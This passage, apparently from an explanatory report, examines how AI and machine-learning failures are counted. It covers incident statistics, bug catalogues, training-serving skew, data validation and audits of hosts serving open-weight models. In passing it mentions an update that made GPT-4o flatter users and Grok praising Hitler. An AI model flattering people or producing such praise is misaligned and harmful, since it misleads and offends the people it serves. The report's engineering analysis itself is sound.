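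Labelling each incident with a single cause also makes each type of cause look rarer than it is. Suppose code is the main cause of 20 incidents in 100, and 30 of the other 80 would not have happened without some lesser mistake in the code. Code would be listed as the cause of 20 incidents, though better code could have prevented 50. So the share of incidents attributed to a cause is not an estimate of how many failures good engineering practice could prevent.

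Leaving out unexplained incidents also distorts the counts. Chen and colleagues needed a detailed root-cause analysis for each incident, so they excluded those without one. The Codex team's 2025 inquiry, which found no single fault to blame, might not have qualified. If 900 of 1,000 incidents were loud and 100 were silent, and engineers explained 90% of the loud ones but only 30% of the silent ones, a sample of explained incidents would contain 810 loud and 30 silent cases. Silent failures would make up 3.6% of the sample, although they were 10% of the incidents.

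Counting only severe incidents has a similar effect, because a fault that makes 0.8% of answers worse may never get a high severity rating, even if it lasts a month.

Finally, both counts come from Microsoft, and outsiders cannot recheck them because the company keeps the records confidential. Chen and colleagues warn that the mix may differ elsewhere because Microsoft's tools remove some bugs and resolve some incidents before customers notice. The engineers who keep the servers running also write most of the records. They see the problems they are called in to repair, while complaints that a model is too flattering probably go to someone else.

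### What public status pages record

Outside researchers have tried to avoid the confidentiality problem by using the pages where providers announce their own outages. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) examines how eight language model services from three providers fail and recover. Its data, published as *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), come from the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, and run to 31 August 2024. An overlapping group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam then built a program to automate the work, described in *FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025).

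Anyone can repeat this kind of study, and unlike the Microsoft papers, it allows comparisons between companies. It reveals much less about causes, because a status page mainly records when a service had trouble, and many notices give no cause. Uptime figures also don't naturally capture bad answers, since a server that returns them is still up.

The provider also decides what to post, as it does with postmortems. News reports based on the same pages aren't an independent check. For example, Notebookcheck (2026) relied on OpenAI's own incident history to report errors across ChatGPT and Codex on 3 September 2026.

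### Bug catalogues

Open-source projects discuss their bugs in public, so researchers can study them directly. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) catalogues 929 bugs in five engines: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. The researchers read the error reports, source code, developers' discussions and proposed repairs, then sorted the bugs by hand by symptom and cause.

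*Beyond Microservices* (2026), a paper on methods for finding the causes of failures, reports that the catalogue has 28 types of cause. More than 35% of the bugs caused problems other than crashes, such as hangs or wrong output, which are harder to detect and diagnose. Severe incidents at Microsoft suggest that most failures are easy to notice, while this catalogue suggests that silent failures are common. Both can be true, because a bug enters the catalogue when somebody reports it to the project, however few people it affected.

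The five engines had broadly similar patterns of symptoms and causes, with correlations above 0.5, so a company that uses one of them can learn something from bugs in the others. But much of the variation is not shared, and the catalogue leaves out the private engines at the largest AI companies.

*Beyond Microservices* also summarises an analysis of bugs in vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The leading cause, at about 40%, was API misuse, where one piece of software calls another's functions in a way they were not designed for. Bugs in older machine-learning libraries were more often in the algorithms. The projects' existing tests missed most of the bugs, often because the test cases were inadequate. These findings fit the Mars Climate Orbiter failure and Anthropic's mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, where each side of an interface worked by itself.

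People who run a downloaded model on their own computers have to set up everything around it, and they face their own kinds of failure. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analyses 705 failures reported by users of open-source models. The researchers labelled the reports by hand, choosing accurate diagnosis over a larger sample, and published the labelled data. They found that the main obstacles to reliability were the users' computing environments, configurations and deployment methods, rather than flaws in the models.

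That is good evidence about people who run their own models, but weaker evidence about hosted chatbots, whose users never have to install a compatible driver. Self-selected reporting also favours the result, because a person whose model fails to start will ask for help, while a person who gets a mediocre answer may blame the model and never file a report.

A bug catalogue also cannot measure the share of AI problems that come from software, because it includes only software problems. A list of inference-engine bugs, for example, would not include a model's habit of flattering people. A catalogue can show which faults are common among those that people report, but it gives the same weight to a bug that one developer noticed on a laptop as to one that garbled answers for a million people.

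### Counting outages, bugs or harms

Collections of harmful AI incidents start from the harm rather than the fault. They list an event because an AI system hurt, deceived or offended somebody and the event became known, usually through the press. Reporters can describe what a chatbot wrote but cannot inspect its code, so the entries often omit the technical cause or rely on the company's account of it.

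An entry written too early can also give the wrong cause. An early entry on Grok's praise of Hitler could have relied on the Grok account's first explanation, which xAI replaced within days. An entry can also give an incomplete cause, as the OECD's does for the intrusions during Irregular's tests.

Even when every incident is labelled correctly, the share attributed to each cause depends on which incidents a catalogue includes. A collection of "AI harms" would omit most outages, even those that annoy millions of people, because a chatbot that is offline cannot insult or mislead anyone. A log of outages would omit the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because it never took the service down.

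An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose an AI company has 200 problems in a year. Software faults stop the service 120 times and silently make answers worse 40 times, and learned behaviour causes the other 40 problems. The outage log records all 120 stoppages and 4 of the silent faults. The bug tracker includes 60 stoppages, 10 silent faults and 4 cases of learned behaviour. A public collection of harms includes 2 stoppages, 4 silent faults and 12 cases of learned behaviour.

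| What the record counts | Faults that stop the service | Silent faults | Learned behaviour | Share due to ordinary faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that happened | 120 | 40 | 40 | 80% |
| Outages | 120 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Bug reports | 60 | 10 | 4 | 95% |
| Harms | 2 | 4 | 12 | 33% |

All four shares describe the same company in the same year, and every row is labelled correctly. Someone reading only the outage log would conclude that the model never causes trouble, while someone reading only the harm collection would conclude that it causes most of the trouble. Microsoft's published counts resemble the outage row. The bug catalogues are even more selective than the bug-report row, because their researchers keep only software bugs.

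The harm figure is the least stable because it rests on few cases. If the collection included a quarter of the silent faults instead of a tenth, it would have 10 of them, and the share due to ordinary faults would rise from 33% to 50%. Outsiders may notice a harmful answer without recognising the fault behind it, and whoever files the entry will then tend to blame the model.

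## Engineers' accounts of machine-learning pipelines: technical debt and mismatched data

Many faults in machine-learning systems never enter an incident record. For example, a table may stop updating and make recommendations slightly worse, but nobody files a report because everything still runs. The engineers who maintain the pipelines are most likely to know about such faults, and some have described them in papers, guides and interviews. Many of their examples come from systems that rank apps, videos or other items. These systems need a constant supply of fresh data, so their pipelines have many chances to fail.

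### Hidden technical debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shortcuts in software to borrowing money. A shortcut saves time at first, but every later change takes more work until somebody cleans up the code. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, apply this idea to systems at Google. They argue that machine-learning systems build up debt easily because they have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others that come from their data. For example, standard tools can list the code that depends on a certain function, but few tools can list the models that depend on a certain column of data.

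The engineers' best-known claim is that the model is a small part of the system. Most of the rest is "glue code", which converts data into the form that a general-purpose learning package needs and converts the results back. In an online shop, such code might collect clicks, match them to products and pass the model's scores to the web page. The paper suggests that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, but these figures are not based on a count of lines. Even an exact count would not show where the faults are, since a small part of the code can contain many of the bugs.

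A second claim is that "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines its inputs, so altering one can change how much the model relies on the others. Suppose a model estimates the prices of flats from their floor area, which another program reports as 20% too large. A flat of 100 square metres that sells for €300,000 appears in the data as 120 square metres, so the model learns a price of €2,500 per square metre, and its estimates are right. If another team then corrects the program without telling anyone, the model's estimate for the same flat falls to €250,000. Sculley's team warn about unannounced improvements like this. "Everything" is an exaggeration for simple models, though. If a model only adds up its inputs and nobody retrains it, changing one input does not affect what the others contribute.

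Inputs that a model barely needs can also cause trouble. In one of the paper's examples, a company changes its product numbers and gives the model both the old and new numbers. New products have only a new number, but the model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions for those products get worse.

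The paper also warns about "undeclared consumers", people or programs that use a model's output without its engineers knowing. For example, a bank's model might write each customer's estimated risk of missing a payment to a shared log. The marketing team starts using the log and stops sending offers to anyone with a risk above 30%. If the engineers retrain the model and its estimates rise a little, thousands of customers may stop getting offers, and neither team will understand why.

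Code from old experiments also accumulates. Engineers often try an alternative method by adding a branch to the live program. Each branch takes little work to add, but soon there are too many combinations to test. The paper cites Knight Capital as a warning, although the code involved there, Power Peg, was a retired trading function that the SEC did not describe as an experiment.

Settings multiply in a similar way, and Sculley and colleagues have seen engineers treat them as an afterthought. They describe a system in which anyone training a model on one autumn's data has to remember that the logs for one input are wrong from 14 to 17 September, that a second input has no data before 7 October, and that the code for a third must change on 1 November because the log format changed. They must also remember that a fourth input is not available in live use, so engineers have to substitute something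 else.

Later work has tested some of these claims better than others. Microsoft found that configuration caused about a quarter of the severe incidents it counted, which supports the warning about settings. Google found that most of the pipeline outages it counted had little to do with machine learning, which supports the idea that the surrounding software deserves more attention than the model. The evidence for the 5% figure and the danger of unknown users is still mainly the engineers' experience.

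### Skew and a change in the world

Training–serving skew is the best documented of these data problems. It occurs when the training pipeline produces different input values for a request than the live system gives the model. If the values match for every request but the requests themselves have changed, engineers call the change drift.

A bicycle-hire firm might use a model to predict demand from the temperature. An unusual heatwave would cause drift, because the training data contains no such days. Skew would occur if the model was trained on Celsius and the live weather feed switched to Fahrenheit. The model would then treat a mild day of 68°F as 68°C, which is hotter than any day on record. Retraining on recent data usually helps with drift, but it would not fix this skew if the training pipeline still used Celsius, because the new model would be trained on Celsius too.

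Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's practice, uses "skew" more broadly, for any difference between performance in training and in use, including drift and feedback loops. But his way of measuring it separates the causes. A model might be right 90% of the time on its training data, 87% on similar data held back from training, 86% on data from the next day and 79% in live use. The first drop always occurs. The second shows how quickly the model goes out of date. The third should not exist, because the same model should give exactly the same answer to the same example in training and in live use. Zinkevich says a discrepancy there "probably indicates an engineering error".

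Engineers sometimes make training data and live data differ on purpose, which is not a fault by the working test. People click more on whatever is at the top of a list, so a model trained on clicks would overrate items shown there. Zinkevich advises giving the model each item's position during training and the same default position for every item in live use. The model can then attribute the extra clicks to position rather than to the item.

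### How the two sides come apart

The most obvious cause of skew is having two pieces of code that calculate the same feature (an input value such as a customer's number of recent purchases). Training processes millions of old records together, while the live system handles each request as it arrives, so engineers often write the calculation twice. Almeida, writing for the Brazilian bank Nubank, adds that the people who train a model are usually not the people who put it into service. The two versions can then differ slightly. For example, one may count purchases over 30 calendar days and the other over 720 hours. At noon, only the first total would include a purchase made at 9 a.m. thirty days earlier.

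The usual remedy is to run the same code in training and serving. Zinkevich advises against using different programming languages for the two, since that makes sharing code almost impossible. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a language model that ranks job candidates and uses one versioned set of formatting rules for both training and serving. The same risk of a mismatch arises when several companies host one language model and each formats conversations in its own way.

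Changing a unit or default value can have the same effect, even if nobody touches the model's code. For example, if a team changes the value for customers with no recorded purchases from 0 to 999, a model that has learned to associate high numbers with loyalty will treat those customers as highly loyal.

Missing values are harder to notice because programs usually fill them in. If the live system cannot find a customer's age in time, it may send the model a zero or the average age, which is a valid number with nothing to mark it as a substitute. A value can also be present but old. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from skew and proposes limiting how stale each feature may become.

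The last cause is information that is available in training but not yet at prediction time. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) calls the worst form "future leakage". If a training example includes things the user did after the request, the model learns to use them. It then scores very well in tests on old data but loses that advantage with real users, because their later actions haven't happened yet.

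Filtering by time is not enough to solve this. Suppose a user watches short videos at 9:00 and 9:10 and a long one at 9:05, and the record of the long one reaches the server at 9:40. When the live model handles a request at 9:15, its input includes only the two short videos. If engineers train a new model on that request the next day and keep the records of everything watched before 9:15, its input includes all three. *USDB* (2026), a paper on storage for recommendations at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, says the system must therefore also track which records were available to the live model.

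### Seconds and milliseconds

A change of units shows why such a fault can go unnoticed. Suppose an online shop uses the time *t* that a visitor spends on a page to predict whether they will buy something. The model calculates a score *z* and turns it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). In training, *t* is in seconds, but an update to the website then makes the live system send milliseconds, so every value is 1,000 times as large.

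The table uses two invented formulas, *z* = −3 + 0.02*t* and *z* = −3 + 0.5 × ln *t*. The second uses a logarithm because engineers often take the logarithm of a quantity that varies widely.

| Time on the page | First formula, seconds | First formula, milliseconds | Second formula, seconds | Second formula, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5.7% | 100% | 13.6% | 83.3% |
| 60 seconds | 14.2% | 100% | 27.8% | 92.4% |
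| 300 seconds | 95.3% | 100% | 46.3% | 96.5% |

The first formula gives every visitor a 100% chance of buying. Anyone who looked at the scores would see the problem, but the program would not report an error, because 100% is a valid probability. With the second formula, the fault multiplies everyone's predicted odds of buying by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so the scores still vary and keep their order.

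The harm depends on how the shop uses the scores. If it only ranks visitors, the second formula works as well as before. If it offers a discount to everyone with less than a 50% chance of buying, all three visitors should get one, but after the update none do. The shop might attribute the lower sales to the season.

### Measured cases

The clearest published number comes from Google's app store, Google Play. A table that supplied its models had not been updated for six months, and Zinkevich reports that refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. He says that machine-learning systems are especially prone to silent failures like this, because the model adjusts to the stale data and its performance declines gradually. At a hypothetical store with a million installs a day, 2% would be about 20,000 installs a day by the end of the six months. The daily loss would be smaller at first, when the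 table was nearly up to date, so the total would be less than six months at that rate.

Google Play also found a fault by comparing the statistics of its live logs with those of its training data for the same day. A few features that were always present in the training data were always missing from the logs. In an experiment with real users, removing this mismatch raised the install rate on the store's main landing page by 2%. This result is the same size as the one for the stale table, but the faults are different, so they may well be separate incidents.

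Engineers working on YouTube's home page began to save the exact features that the live model used and to train on those. Zinkevich reports "significant quality improvements" and simpler code but gives no figure.

Meta's *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied an early ranking step for Reels, Instagram's short videos. The step has to score about 1,000 videos for each request within a few hundredths of a second, so Meta calculated a numerical summary of each video in advance and stored it. Training always used the latest summaries, but the live system used stored ones, which could be hours old and came from a different data source. Some new videos had no stored summary. The model's prediction error was 5–12% higher in live use than in training, depending on the task.

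Meta's engineers then trained the model together with the store, so that training and live use read the same summaries. The gap fell from 12.11% to 1.64% when the model predicted which videos the system would select, but only from 5.24% to 3.42% when it predicted which ones people would share. Something other than the stored summaries must cause much of the second gap. Na and colleagues also report 5–6% more engagement with new videos, but the redesign changed how fresh the summaries were and how many videos got a score, so that gain does not measure the harm from skew alone. Part of the original mismatch was also a known tradeoff for speed, which makes it a poor example of a bug.

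*USDB* reports that engineers at ByteDance "frequently" see a model improve in tests on old data and then do worse with real users. It gives mismatched user histories as a primary cause but does not give a figure for how often this happens.

The most direct way to prevent mismatches between training and live data is to save what the live model saw. *Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that saves the raw features from live use and builds the training prompts from them with the same templates. The report says that the prompts are identical "by construction", but also that live and training features agree in "over 99%" of cases. Even a small mismatch rate can affect many prompts. If each prompt contained 100 features and each feature had an independent 1% chance of a mismatch, only about 37% of the prompts would match completely.

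Saving everything also takes a lot of storage when each request includes a long user history. ByteDance saves only the latest actions and some timestamps, and rebuilds the rest from older records. Saved data can also be wrong. If the live system sends nonsense values for one feature, a model trained on the saved data will learn from them, and the feature will be useless even though training and serving match.

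### How a data check works, and what it misses

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that engineers should treat data and algorithms as equally important assets, because data errors can cancel any gains from a better model. The paper comes from Google, whose pipelines check petabytes of data every day, according to Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*.

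A check usually starts with a schema, a list of what each column should contain. For the shop's page times, the schema might require a number between 0 and 3,600 that is present in at least 95% of records. A one-minute visit recorded in milliseconds, as 60,000, would fail. Google's training course recommends using the same schema for training data and live data, with separate checks on anything the schema leaves out, such as the share of missing values. A rule that no feature may appear twice would have rejected the file of duplicated rows that brought down Cloudflare's network.

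The second step compares whole distributions. One simple measure of distance is the largest difference in the share of any single value, max |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|, where *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the shares of the value *v* in training and in live use. Suppose the training data have 60% Android phones, 38% iPhones and 2% unknown, while the live data have 50%, 32% and 18%. The differences are 10, 6 and 16 percentage points, so the distance is 0.16. If the threshold is 0.05, the program raises an alarm, and the jump in unknown phones suggests that a lookup is failing.

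*deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a paper about a tool from Amazon, describes how the tool suggests rules automatically from a profile of the data and sets thresholds from past measurements. This saves engineers work in choosing rules and thresholds, but if the past data already contain a fault, the suggested rules will accept it.

Low alarm thresholds produce many false alarms. If a pipeline checks 500 features a day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, engineers will get about five false alarms a day. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested a method on Instagram's data and found that it improved precision, the share of alarms that point to a real problem, by an average factor of 2.1. If one alarm in five was genuine before, about two in five would be genuine afterwards, and more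 than half of the engineers' investigations would still be of false alarms.

Other faults leave the distributions unchanged. If a faulty program shuffles page times among visitors, the live data contain the same numbers in the same proportions, so the distance is zero. Google Play's stale table might have passed the check for a similar reason, since six-month-old values can look much like current ones as a group. A fault that affects 0.5% of requests cannot shift any share by more than half a percentage point, so a threshold of 0.05 won't catch it. The check also can't tell skew from drift, because a real change in customers' phones would raise the same alarm as a broken lookup.

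Running the same request through both pipelines and comparing the results avoids most of these problems. The comparison finds swapped values and errors that affect only small groups, and drift doesn't distort it because both pipelines handle the same request. It still misses errors that both pipelines share.

### What engineers told interviewers

Shreya Shankar, who led the Instagram work, also led an interview study of how engineers find such errors, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024). The team spoke to 18 engineers for 45 to 75 minutes each in 2021 and 2022. All were responsible for models in live use, in fields that included finance, chatbots and self-driving cars.

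Four of the engineers said that a large gap between a model's accuracy in tests and its accuracy just after release was a sign of a bug. Engineers can measure that gap only if the right answers arrive quickly. A shop soon learns whether a visitor bought something, but a lender may wait a year to learn whether a customer repaid a loan. Without the answers, engineers looked at their data checks or divided the predictions by customer or type of case to find a group with unusual results. One counted the values in a column and asked why a table that should cover 50 states had only 40.

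A few kinds of bug came up repeatedly. Four engineers mentioned using information that would not exist at prediction time, and four mentioned accidentally flipped labels. Most of the others were one-offs, such as a corrupted value used to fill gaps in the data, or a data field with half its entries missing for a "long time". Engineers can write a check for a bug they have seen, but a long list of unique bugs gives them little idea of what to check next.

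One engineer described new training code in which somebody had swapped two variables. Training accuracy was high, but a colleague found the mistake during code review. The engineer thought no test would have found it, only "someone just curiously reading the code". By the working test, the mistake is an ordinary software fault.

Engineers commonly complained about alerts. One who worked on recommendations said about 90% of them needed no immediate action, and another said "no one knows how to set" the thresholds. Experienced engineers preferred skimming the alerts to switching them off, but newcomers on their first shifts did not know which ones to worry about.

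Sculley and colleagues used the term "pipeline jungles" for tangled programs that prepare data. The interviews by Shankar's team also show how such tangles grow, including among rules that act after a model has made its prediction. Engineers said that retraining a model after a bug took too long, so they added rules around it. One model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president because of its many spellings, so the engineer added a rule to match similar strings. The rules stay even after a better model arrives, because nobody knows what would break without them.

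Shankar and colleagues also cite earlier interviews at Microsoft in which engineers and managers described entangled components as a problem. The interviews support "Changing Anything Changes Everything" as a description of what engineers experience, but they cannot measure how large the knock-on effects are.

### How far to trust these accounts

Interviews depend on memory, and people remember one strange bug that took a week to find better than 20 dull ones. Someone who did not mention flipped labels may not have thought of them, so four out of 18 is not an estimate of how common they are. The interviews also could not cover faults that nobody had found.

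The choice of interviewees matters too. Shankar's team recruited the first group through professors' contacts and the rest partly through online professional communities, and 12 of the 18 worked in the western United States. The researchers wanted to build better monitoring and debugging tools, which may have steered the conversations towards problems such tools could solve. They promised anonymity, which let the engineers criticise their employers' systems but prevents outsiders from checking their accounts.

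Google, Meta and ByteDance could each keep unflattering numbers out of the papers their engineers published under their own names. The papers on Reels and on ByteDance's storage also describe the mismatch in order to present a fix for it, so the engineers had a reason to stress its importance. Still, engineers at unrelated companies describe the same few mechanisms, which is good evidence that the mechanisms are real and not limited to one firm.

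To measure how common skew is, someone would have to run a random sample of requests through both pipelines at many companies and count the mismatches. Zinkevich recommends this comparison and says Google teams that tried it "were sometimes surprised by the results", but does not say what they found.

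## Comparing hosts that serve the same model

Outsiders can't follow Zinkevich's advice to run one request through two pipelines if a company keeps its model private. The comparison is easier with open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights and many companies, called hosts, run them and sell access. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 hosts on one routing service in late 2025, 23 of which offered the DeepSeek-V3/R1 models. Hosts tended to charge similar prices for a given model but differed more in speed, context length and error handling.

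A customer can send the same prompts to several hosts and compare the answers. Any consistent difference must come from the software, settings or hardware around the published weights, or from a host that isn't running the model it advertises.

### How a template changes a conversation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. The model writes "I'll take 7" in its hidden reasoning and replies that it has chosen a number. The user then asks whether the number is even.

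A correct chat template turns all this into one text. It begins with a start marker, followed by the user's first request between markers that open and close the user's turn. The model's reasoning and reply come next, between similar markers, and then the user's question. The text ends with a marker that opens the model's next turn, and the model writes its answer from there.

| Template | What the model reads | Likely result |
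|---|---|---|
| Correct | The whole text as described | It says the number is odd |
| Doubled start marker | Two start markers, then the same text | Usually a sensible answer, but more mistakes over many questions |
| Missing reply marker | The text stops after the user's question | It may continue the user's message instead of answering |
| Dropped reasoning | The earlier reply, but not "I'll take 7" | It has to invent a number, and may say it is even |

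Some developers train their models without earlier reasoning in the conversation, and hosts of those models should drop it.

An inference engine can add a second start marker even if the user has prepared the text correctly. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five popular engines and on a reference library, Hugging Face's Transformers. They used the same weights, 16-bit precision and type of chip, and applied each model's template themselves. One engine, Ollama, still added a start marker to the front of the text. Removing it raised the score of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model on a set of school maths problems by 8.34 percentage points. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use a start marker.

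The missing reply marker also broke tool calls in Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's own service using vLLM, an open-source engine. On a set of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service made almost 1,300 valid tool calls and vLLM made 218. The template added the reply marker only if the engine passed it a certain parameter. Moonshot's code accepted this parameter without listing it by name, but vLLM passes only listed parameters, for security reasons, so it dropped this one without an error message. The engineer found the cause by preparing the text outside vLLM and sending it in directly, which fixed most of the failures.

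Another mismatch affected conversations with an empty earlier message. vLLM converted the empty message into a list, but the template was written for plain text, so it printed the list's brackets and labels into the conversation.

### Tokenizers, bits and positions

Even a correct template can fail if the tokenizer doesn't recognise its markers. Each marker should become a single token with its own number. If the host's token table lacks that entry, the tokenizer splits the marker into punctuation and letters, which the model processes as ordinary text. The text still looks right on screen, so the only certain check is to compare the token numbers that reach the model, which the vLLM article calls the "ultimate ground truth".

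Quantization changes a model's weights. If a group of weights lies between −1 and 1, a simple 8-bit scheme rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 1/127, and a 4-bit scheme to the nearest multiple of 1/7. The last row of the table multiplies the three weights by the inputs 2, 10 and 1 and adds the results, as a model does constantly.

| | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.300 | 0.299 | 0.286 |
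| Second weight | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Third weight | −0.620 | −0.622 | −0.571 |
| Weighted sum | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0 |

With 8 bits the sum is off by about 3%, but with 4 bits the sum becomes zero. Real quantization schemes do better because they scale each small group of weights separately and because errors partly cancel over thousands of terms.

Position settings determine how a model calculates the distance between two tokens. A developer might extend a model's context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by dividing every position by four and training it a little more. If a host leaves out the division, the model processes neighbouring tokens as if they were four times as far apart as they were in that training. The context limit is a separate setting, and a host that sets it too low has to reject long conversations or cut them. If it cuts from the beginning, it may remove the system prompt first.

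Hosts can also get the choice of tokens wrong. Ollama applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In the usual method, a token with a score of 20 drops to about 18.2, making it about six times less likely relative to the others at a temperature of 1. The penalty hurts mathematical reasoning, where the same numbers have to appear repeatedly. Pape and colleagues found that switching it off raised one reasoning model's maths score by 11.67 points.

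The same model had the largest gap in the study, at 16.6 points. It scored 78.47% with the reference library and 61.87% with Ollama. Most gaps were much smaller, and Qwen3 4B's maths scores varied by only 0.38 points across all the engines. After the researchers corrected the markers and the penalty, small numerical differences remained but did not consistently favour any engine.

### The test behind the first statistical audit

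Outsiders usually cannot change a host's settings, so they have to work from its answers. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, getting different answers from two hosts doesn't prove that the hosts differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) published the first statistical audit of hosts in *Model Equality Testing*.

The researchers first collected answers from the host and from a reference copy of the model, which they ran on their own computers using the published weights. In the basic test, they gave both 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens, and collected an average of ten answers per extract from each.

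They then measured how similar the answers were by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The distance between the two sides is

*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

where *A* is the average number of matches between two reference answers, *B* is the average between two answers from the host, and *C* is the average between a reference answer and a host answer. If both sides run the same model in the same way, *A*, *B* and *C* should be about equal and *D* close to zero. If two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two host answers at 16, and a mixed pair at 11, *D* is 12 + 16 − 22 = 6.

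*D* is rarely zero even for identical models, so the researchers needed to know how large it gets by chance. They drew both samples from the reference and calculated *D*, many times over. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the value that *D* exceeds in only 1% of these repeats.

The auditors took further steps to avoid failing hosts unfairly. Storing weights in 16 bits is common practice among hosts, so a host failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of the model. The auditors also repeated each audit ten times and failed a host only if at least half of the repeats raised an alarm.

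The researchers tried the test on models they had altered themselves. In one set of experiments, they changed only the numerical precision, to 16, 8 or 4 bits. With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, but it was much weaker at distinguishing 16 bits from full precision. It could also detect a model that had been given a little extra training.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports an audit of 31 commercial endpoints (each is one model at one host) for four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven failed, meaning their outputs differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. At a 1% false-alarm rate, chance alone would produce less than one failure on average. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. For one model, the outputs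 of Perplexity's version were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were.

Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that Together did not see the results before publication. The code is public and most audits cost less than a dollar, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat them.

### Tool calls on hosts of Kimi K2

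Moonshot AI had a commercial reason to check hosts, because users blamed its model when tool calls failed. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. One score measures whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot does. The other measures the share of calls that follow the schema, the required format for a tool's inputs. The table shows some of the results from 15 November 2025 for one version of Kimi K2.

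| Host or engine | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls made | Calls that fit the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |
| vLLM, after the template repairs | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76.00% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 71.96% |

Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service match only about 84% of the time on the first score, which compares when the model calls tools, so Moonshot accepts any host that scores above 80%. Groq's results show why both scores are necessary, since all its calls had the right format but it often called tools at different points than Moonshot's service did.

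A 28% failure rate matters a great deal to an agent that makes many calls. If calls fail independently, only 19% of five-call tasks will finish without a failure, though an agent can often retry.

After the template repairs, the main remaining problem on vLLM was that the model sometimes called tools from earlier in the conversation that were no longer available, which is a learned behavior. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that limits the model to available tools, and vLLM had no equivalent. Four hosts scored between 72% and 73% on the schema test, close to the 73% and 76% of two standard open-source engines. These hosts were probably running such an engine without an Enforcer, but the scores alone don't prove it.

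Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with its K2.6 model, says that wrong decoding settings, such as temperature, caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users had reported. Moonshot's service now enforces the correct settings and checks that customers send back the model's earlier reasoning. The new verifier also includes long mathematics problems, because short tests can miss cache bugs and damage from quantization. A full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

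### OpenAI's open models in 2025

OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which ran a mathematics exam 32 times and a science test 16 times on each host. According to *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* (Durner), Amazon's Bedrock service scored 6.3 points below the leading host on the science test. On the mathematics exam, Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI were both 10% behind.

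The exam has 30 questions, so 32 runs give 960 answers. At 90% accuracy the standard error is about one percentage point, so a gap of 10% is too large to be due to chance. Comparing each host with the best one slightly exaggerates the gaps, because the best score probably includes some luck. Durner notes that later scores were higher, which suggests that at least some of the problems were fixable.

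A smaller test could easily have missed these differences between hosts. 16x Eval, which makes an evaluation tool, tried several hosts on 6 August and found the output "largely consistent", with a few exceptions. Its test included drawing charts from data and used only a couple of attempts per host.

### Audits in 2026

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, compared six other companies' versions of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's official service. The researchers sent each of 12 prompts to each service 50 times, asked for a one-token answer, and compared how often each answer appeared with the official probabilities. All six companies' versions differed from those probabilities, while the official service matched them. In 2024, about a third of Gao's endpoints failed, but the two studies used different models and tests, so they don't show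 whether hosts have become worse.

The differences also did not predict scores on a hard science test. DigitalOcean, the host with the most erratic long answers, passed 82.6% of the programming tasks that required the least output and 13.6% of those that required the most. But long tasks are harder on any host, and the researchers took the two measurements at different times, so they treat the connection between erratic answers and failed tasks as tentative.

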